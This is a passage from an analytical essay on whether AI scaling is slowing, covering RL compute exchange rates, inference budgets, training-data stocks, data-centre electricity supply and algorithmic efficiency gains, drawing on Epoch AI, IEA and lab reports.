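Ord guesses that the missing information will show up as a lack of breadth, because pretraining covers everything people write about, while RL improves the skills that developers choose to train. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found something similar in small models (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They trained two open-weight models, one Qwen and one Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's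 training improved its coding without broadly improving its other skills.

Their explanation differs from Ord's. They argue that RL mostly changes which strategies a model prefers, so a strategy that works in mathematics can displace one that another task needs. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies before RL and 2.66 after. About 13% of its answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts before RL, but that is too few attempts to show that the strategy was new to the model. Frontier developers train on far more varied tasks, which may avoid much of this narrowing.

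### Ord's factor of 10,000

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates how much compute RL needs to match the gains from longer reasoning. He starts from two charts OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on the AIME against RL compute and against inference compute, each over about a hundredfold range. Across that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

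Each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% took 100 times as much inference compute, and would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

The result depends on how one extends the line. A straight line through the percentages gives a factor of about 4,300. Ord thinks the points lie in the middle of an S-shaped curve, which would make log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, a fairer scale. On that scale the RL gain is almost exactly half the inference gain, and the factor is about 11,000. Ord also uses a chart from the launch of o3, in which four tenfold increases in RL raised accuracy on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%. For that chart, the straight line gives about 7,400 and log-odds give about 4,500. So 10,000 is towards the high end of the estimates, but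 it is the right order of magnitude for this test.

Ord's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI used about 10 times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits his rule that 10 times the RL compute gives the same gain as 3 times the inference compute. GPT-5 also needed about a third of o3's tokens on two tests, but Ord infers the tenfold increase in GPT-5's RL compute from the rule, so that comparison can't confirm the rule.

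He then extends the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one of them from research on board games, suggest that 1,000 times the inference is worth 100 times the training compute, roughly one GPT generation. Doubling the number of tenfold steps again gives Ord's rough exchange rate:

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

The last figure is the least certain, because converting inference into RL squares the number and any error in it. RL would need 90,000 times the compute if the true inference figure were 300, and 9 million times if it were 3,000.

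Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because it started from so little compute. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. In Ord's illustration, if o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much for o3 would add only 10%. Such increases stop being cheap once RL costs as much as pretraining, which xAI's chart suggested had happened with Grok 4 in July 2025. From there, ten times as much RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord concluded that developers could afford perhaps one or two more cheap jumps. A gain the size of a GPT generation from RL alone would take about as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

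### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that RL pays off largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. But it treats the factor of 10,000 "with a grain of salt", because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and Ord estimated the slopes from a few points.

The complaint about the axes is mostly out of date. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's essay from November 2025, reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. The complaint about the number of points still stands, and nearly all the evidence comes from one company's models on one kind of mathematics test.

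Epoch AI's better objection is that methods change. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was such a small part of the training cost that there was little reason to economise on it. Epoch AI expects that developers have since found better methods and built better practice tasks. It cites an experiment in which one RL method improved a model more than twice as fast as a standard one. The experiment shows that the slope can change, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so it doesn't show how much the leading companies have changed it.

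Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, and ended by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses during 2026 makes that conclusion look wrong, but doesn't affect his comparison of RL with inference.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

The experiment Epoch AI cites comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) looking for an RL counterpart to the pretraining scaling laws. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and fitted an S-shaped curve:

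R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, after RL compute C. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Their best method had a B of about 2, which gives:

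| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 3 × C_mid | 90% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% |

Increasing compute tenfold from C_mid nearly doubles the gain, and the next tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point of it. A single exchange rate between RL and anything else is hard to defend because the rate depends on how far along the curve a run is.

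The best method's fitted ceiling was only 61%. The ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the training method, and developers can raise it. In one set-up, doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute.

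Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the pass rate at 100,000 was close to the forecast. But this tested only one doubling of compute, whereas Ord's argument involves increases by factors of thousands.

Cheng and colleagues show that a ceiling is hard to predict. They fitted the S-curve and a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, to two RL runs. Over the first 200 training steps, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, but the performance of the one trained on mathematics and code began to flatten. The forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. The smooth logarithmic gains from RL that Meta's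 *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports for the company's April 2026 model could therefore still hit a ceiling just beyond the end of the chart.

The returns to RL also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then ran RL on chess puzzles. Chess let them vary both stages with little compute and check every move. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

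For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so the percentages may not carry over. If the pattern does carry over, though, the stronger pretraining of 2026 should also have made RL more productive, and Ord's exchange rate, which comes from 2024 and 2025 models, would understate how productive RL is on newer ones.

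### What larger inference budgets buy

Ord describes a climb from 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase in inference as common on reasoning-heavy tests. That is 30 points per tenfold increase. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether such gains continue at much larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five hard tests and compared scores at the usual token budget with scores at a larger one. The last column converts their average gains to a common scale:

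| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
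| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

None of these gains comes near 30 points. On some tests, the usual budgets are already far enough along the curve that one would expect slower gains. TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because its budget increased only slightly, but HealthBench scores barely changed with over 600 times the tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

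The method probably overstates how much the larger budgets help. Models could submit many answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, a checker told the model whether each answer was correct, which few users could do for an open-ended question.

On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4's and GPT-5's scores levelled off early as the inference budget grew, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. So better training makes additional inference more valuable, as Ord's comparison of the two Sonnets also suggests.

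Gains have lasted longest in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau, on simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. McFadyen and colleagues ran ten models on shorter hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

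FrontierML, a more recent test published by the company Induction Labs in October 2026, gives AI agents 21 long tasks and a dollar budget for compute and data. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 45.4 on the smallest budget, $10, to 52.4 on $50 and 58.8 on $200. That is about 10 points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no sign of slowing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, rose only from 25.5 to 29.6 over the same range, or about 3 points per tenfold increase.

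More reasoning can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models of 32 billion parameters on AIME problems with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Each extra 500 tokens helped less than the last, and accuracy fell beyond about 12,000. Both models date from early 2025, and the later models in the institute's tests could benefit from using millions of tokens on some tasks.

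A model can make several attempts at once instead of reasoning for longer. McFadyen and colleagues split the token budget of one long attempt across ten separate short ones and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs a lot of work to make progress. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

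Meta reports a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam when several agents work on a problem together. It says adding agents gives better results than letting one agent reason for longer, with a similar wait. This saves time, but every agent's tokens still cost money.

### Paying once and paying every time

The average cost of using a model is

F/n + c

where F is the cost of training, n is the number of times people use the model and c is the inference cost of each use. If training costs $1 billion and people use the model 10 billion times, training adds 10 cents to each use. With 100 billion uses it adds 1 cent. But if the model needs three times as many tokens to give a good answer, c triples however many customers there are.

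This gives a company with many customers a reason to keep paying for RL, even if RL scales as poorly as Ord estimates. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and half of that is RL. Ten times the RL would add $4.5 billion. By Ord's rule, the same improvement from inference would take three times as many tokens, adding twice the current cost of running the model. RL is then cheaper for any company that spends more than $2.25 billion running the model. The next tenfold increase in RL would add $45 billion, raising the threshold to $22.5 billion. Ord's limit on cheap RL still applies, but companies with heavy use should reach it later than others.

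A developer can save the longest reasoning for hard problems or charge more for it. The cost is hardest to avoid on hard problems, though, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a human expert would take, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*. A capability that depends on very long reasoning therefore first reaches the customers who can pay for it.

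Epoch AI thinks this burden is temporary, and estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

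This is consistent with Ord's argument, which concerns the cost of the newest capabilities. A customer who can wait a year pays much less, but one who always wants the best model keeps paying for long reasoning, because each new model makes harder and longer tasks possible. If the number of tokens needed at the frontier grows faster than the price per token falls, that customer's bill rises.

Developers can also replace some of the repeated cost of long reasoning with a one-off training cost. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens before its reasoning lengthened again. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to write out reasoning on many problems, then trains a smaller, cheaper model on the results. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well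 on benchmarks, so its estimate of falling costs may be too optimistic for customers whose work doesn't resemble the benchmarks.

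## Are data and electricity becoming the limit?

Scaling laws predict what a developer gains from more data and compute, assuming more is available. But the stock of human writing is finite, and power plants and grid connections take years to build. A shortage of data or electricity would end scaling only if developers could not buy more, or a substitute, at any price. Otherwise, it would make each step slower or more expensive.

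### How much text is there?

The best-known estimates come from one group of researchers, mostly at Epoch AI. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the forecast with a more careful count.

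The revision starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted the total for quality and repeated use. Much of the web is junk, and experiments suggested that developers can use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model worse. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, which they treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion, which is a fifth of 510 trillion, tripled.

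The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest to about 330 trillion tokens. The median forecast was therefore that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text has held up poorly, since pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic fell quickly in 2026. One reason is that the forecast defined quality too narrowly. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could train better models than collections chosen by people.

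The later forecast still looks reasonable. Under Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C operations uses √(20C/6) tokens. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, puts recent frontier runs at around 10^26 operations, and outside guesses for the largest go up to 10^27. Those runs would need about 18 trillion and 58 trillion tokens, or 6% and 19% of the effective stock of 300 trillion. If compute keeps growing four to five times a year, a run would use the whole stock around the start of 2029 if growth starts from 10^27 operations, or in the second half of 2030 if it starts from 10^26. Developers who train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, to make it cheaper to run, would exhaust the stock about a year earlier.

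Running out of text might also matter less than it sounds. In Hoffmann's formula, increasing the training data from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to 300 trillion divides the part of the loss due to limited data by about 4.5, which leaves less than 0.04 for any further text to remove. This extrapolates the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it, and even a small fall in loss can matter on long tasks.

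Other stocks of human data would delay a shortage only briefly because demand grows so fast. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding this data to what is on the web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, even if developers could overcome the privacy problems and get rival companies to share their data. Existing images and video, converted into equivalent tokens, would not prevent the shortage either.

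### Training on the same text again

Repeating data is the simplest substitute for new text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models on several passes over the same data and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the maximum gain from repetition is equivalent to having between 3 and 15 times the original data. Reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient, so they cap the gain at 5. Most developers make between one and four passes.

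In Hoffmann's formula, five times the data cuts the data term by 36%. Repeating data can provide this gain only once, and the 300 trillion figure already includes it, so repetition only delays the shortage.

### When synthetic data helps and when it degrades a model

Models can write far faster than people. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But another model may learn little from this output that it could not have learned from the original human text.

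Synthetic data makes models worse when developers repeatedly train them on the unfiltered output of earlier models. Each generation loses some of the variety of the human text, and its output becomes less realistic. Suppose each model writes an unusual kind of sentence 10% less often than the text it learned from. After ten generations, that kind of sentence is only about a third as common as in the original. In the studies that Villalobos and colleagues review, repeated training on synthetic data brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns. Mixing it with human text, or making it more varied, reduced the damage.

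Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games entirely from games against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic geometry problems. The rules of a game determine who won, so each game gives the model information it did not already have, as does a proof that passes a checker or a program that passes its tests. Villalobos and colleagues, whose review covers research only up to 2024, were unsure whether this success would carry over to ordinary language, which has no reliable checker.

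Distillation is another useful kind of synthetic data, but it can't advance the frontier by itself because someone has to train the stronger model first.

### Paying people for data and tasks

Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 90 trillion tokens, less than a third of the effective stock. Paid writing can be worthwhile for particular kinds of data, but it is a very expensive way to enlarge a general pretraining set.

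An expert's time produces much more training material when spent writing problems with checkable answers for RL. If a model makes 16 attempts of 12,000 tokens each, one short problem yields about 190,000 tokens. But grading each attempt provides less information as the model improves, only about 0.08 bits once it succeeds 99% of the time, so developers have to keep buying harder problems.

AI labs also have to buy training problems in many fields. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on one kind of problem may do little to improve other skills, so labs have to pay part of the cost again for each new skill. An expert-written task can be very valuable at first, but its value falls once the model has mastered it.

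Together, these substitutes make it unlikely that a shortage of text alone will end scaling. They work better for mathematics and programming than for subjects where software can't check answers, so a shortage would probably make progress more uneven across subjects.

### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW). That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world consumption.

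AI accounts for only part of this demand, but that part is growing faster. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. Demand is also concentrated in a few places. In the United States, data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and that share could reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026).

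The largest single sites now draw as much as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the biggest in November 2026, counting only the power available to the computing hardware:

| Site | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 824 |

San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI infers the power capacity of many data centers from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site divides its capacity among many jobs, so a single training run may use much less than all of it.

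Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 drew about 19 MW. Training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, drew about 110 MW. Power per frontier training run has grown about 2.1-fold a year since 2010.

### Working out the growth in power

Training compute grows much faster than power because chips do more work per unit of energy each year and because training runs have become longer. A run that takes twice as long needs half the power for the same compute. So

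growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI expects the power drawn by the largest training run to grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would bring it to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. The bottom of that range matches past growth. Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four to five times a year and the efficiency of leading chips to improve 1.4 times a year. Longer runs also reduce the power needed, because they spread the compute over more time. Runs used to lengthen by 26% to 50% a year, but many now last over 100 days and developers don't want to wait much longer for a result, so Epoch AI expects them to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the gains in efficiency and run length gives power growth of 2.4 to 3.2 times a year, slightly above Epoch AI's own forecast.

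The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. If we start from Grok 3's 110 MW, we can work out when one training run would need that much:

| Growth in power per year | One run reaches 7 GW |
|---|---|
| 2.2 times (Epoch AI, low) | spring 2030 |
| 2.4 times (slow case above) | end of 2029 |
| 2.9 times (Epoch AI, high) | start of 2029 |
| 3.2 times (fast case above) | second half of 2028 |

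No planned site is close to that size. The largest on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in spring 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow from New Carlisle's 1.04 GW today to about 3.6 GW by then. The difference may be an early sign of slowing, but Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has begun, so a bigger one could still appear.

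The size of a power plant is also a soft limit, because a data centre can draw on several plants through the grid and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple campuses. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though it thinks developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run out makes the engineering harder.

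### What slows the supply

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that electricity is the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between how much power exists and how quickly a new site can get it.

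The optimists have a good case on total power supply. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes a Duke University report which found that US grids could connect roughly 100 GW of new demand without new power plants or grid upgrades, because grids are built for a few hours of peak demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky gives a figure of 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times to cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours a year at full power. But training runs need steady power, and as Ostrovsky notes, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. He also projects that US AI data centres will need about 100 GW by the end of the decade, which would use up the spare capacity.

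The price of electricity is unlikely to limit companies that can afford the chips. CFR's figures for Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, imply a cost of at least $20 billion for each gigawatt. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use about $1.3 billion of electricity. If that price doubled, the extra cost each year would be under 7% of the cost of building the site.

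Getting connected to the grid is much harder. Grid operators must study how each new plant or data centre will affect the flow of power, and they have a long backlog. Works in Progress, a magazine, reports that the median US power plant's wait for a connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. If training compute kept growing 4.5 times a year, it would grow about a thousandfold in 55 months.

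Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from natural gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. The IEA is doubtful about doing this at a larger scale. A site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cope with breakdowns and swings in demand. Gas turbines are also in short supply because orders rose 70% in 2025. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the planned on-site gas projects in the United States have started clearing land or building.

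Chips are another constraint. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Leading developers can outbid other buyers, so for them the shortage mostly means higher prices. But however much buyers pay, the industry as a whole can't get more memory in a given year than factories can make.

### Local opposition and the votes of November 2026

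On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, and data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that growth in electricity demand was associated with lower average retail prices at the state level. A large new customer can lower prices by helping to pay for the existing grid, but can raise them if the utility has to build more. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed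 up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

A developer blocked by a local vote can look for another town, but state restrictions would be harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, home to the Abilene site, called during her campaign for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which would make building more expensive but not stop it. A moratorium would stop new projects in Texas for as long as it lasted. Companies could then build in other states or abroad, but each place that closes lengthens the queue elsewhere.

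### If power grows more slowly than compute needs

The IEA's forecast can help estimate how much a power shortage could slow scaling. The agency expects electricity use by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the rate in 2025. It also thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely.

If the power for the largest training runs also grows 25% a year, while chips improve and runs lengthen as Epoch AI expects, compute would grow about 1.25 × 1.4 × 1.15 = 2 times a year, instead of four to five times. A tenfold increase in compute, which removes about 30% of the reducible loss on Hoffmann's curve, would then take over three years instead of about a year and a half. Better methods could make up some of the difference.

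That estimate assumes that training runs keep the same share of AI's power. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving customers each use about a third, so a developer short of power could still make a run bigger by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. The cost of the run would then include the revenue those chips could have earned.

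## Can better algorithms and more researchers make up for diminishing returns?

A developer that cannot get more power or chips can still look for methods that need less compute. Researchers have been finding such methods for as long as they have trained language models, and AI systems now do part of that work. But some methods help only if training runs keep getting larger, and each new method may take more effort to find than the last.

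### Measuring better methods

A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the operations triples algorithmic efficiency, and therefore effective compute, without extra chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

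Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that pretraining methods improve about threefold a year. Other estimates, which cover the whole training process, run from 3.5-fold to tenfold. On Hoffmann's curve, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the effective compute, so the wait for the next halving depends on how fast raw compute and efficiency grow:

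| What grows each year | Growth in effective compute | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.5-fold, methods unchanged | 4.5-fold | 3.0 |
| Methods threefold, compute unchanged | 3-fold | 4.1 |
| Both | 13.5-fold | 1.7 |
| Methods threefold, compute only twofold because power is short | 6-fold | 2.5 |

If these figures are right, methods that keep improving at the usual rate would make up for much of a power shortage.

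Estimates of algorithmic progress are less reliable than they look, because researchers usually credit better methods with any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain. Some of that improvement has other causes, and cleaner training data is probably the biggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is actually progress in data, and they add that filtering pretraining text seems to be a one-time gain.

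### What falling prices measure

Customers see better methods as lower prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. (The resemblance to the 13.5-fold growth in effective compute is a coincidence.)

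In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report by Roodman and Bye (2026). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times less. Prices fell fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold. They also fall faster when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

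That premium is one reason the 13-fold figure is not a good measure of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed the decline to competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

How fast prices fall also depends on what the customer buys. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for the quality of each model. Prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points), far less than a 13-fold drop. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Roodman's figure applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach an old score, while Zhu's covers the whole market, where newer models generate many more tokens. Zhu's index is also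 fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly figure by 0.49 log points.

Even a 13-fold fall does not show that better methods have offset diminishing returns at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while its capability index has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Training costs have therefore risen about 9% for each extra point, and those costs already reflect all the better methods developers have adopted.

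### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, has reported one of the largest recent gains in pretraining efficiency. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about 1/50 of the compute. The training run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost about $500,000. A later run with ten times as much compute cost about $4 million and produced a model that beat every open base model Magic tested.

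Magic made these measurements itself, on its own test sets. It measured loss per byte of text, so differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison, and it removed test documents that overlapped with its training data. Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, checked the figures for the open models but not for Magic's. The saving also varies with the material and the model used for comparison. Against DeepSeek's model, it was 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems, but against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra it was only 15-fold on the mathematics.

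Magic's training data favours code and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. DeepSeek's model had to learn a full range of subjects, so part of the gap probably reflects what each company chose to teach its model. Specialising saves money for a company that only wants to sell a coding model, but a developer of general-purpose models couldn't save as much this way.

Magic's method starts from a much better point on the curve, but its runs also show the usual diminishing returns. Loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.194 bits per byte as compute rose from about 10^21 to 10^24 operations, with successive tenfold increases cutting it by 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008.

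### Gains that appear only in large runs

Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. Other methods help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. Researchers call these methods scale-dependent, and a developer needs more compute to benefit from them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that AI methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time and together, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

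They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. To reach a fairly high loss, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a lower loss, which takes a bigger run, it needed 29 times less. The reason is that the Transformer's scaling exponent is larger. If the old design has exponent a_old and the new one a_new, the saving f at compute C grows as

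f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

If a_old is three-quarters of a_new, the saving grows as the fourth root of compute. A run 10,000 times larger then increases the saving tenfold, even though the new design hasn't changed.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the measured curves to 2023's compute budgets and estimate that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Following Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. They attribute 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the first two changes, which are scale-dependent. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the scaling exponents and judged them negligible, but they inferred this from the published results of many different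 models. Gundlach's comparison is the more direct test because the team trained both designs under the same conditions. A later paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), accepts that progress could depend on scale.

If Gundlach's team is right, a limit on compute would slow progress in methods too. Developers would get less from existing methods and struggle to discover new ones, because a method that only helps in large runs looks useless in a small experiment. The table above would then understate how much a power shortage would slow progress.

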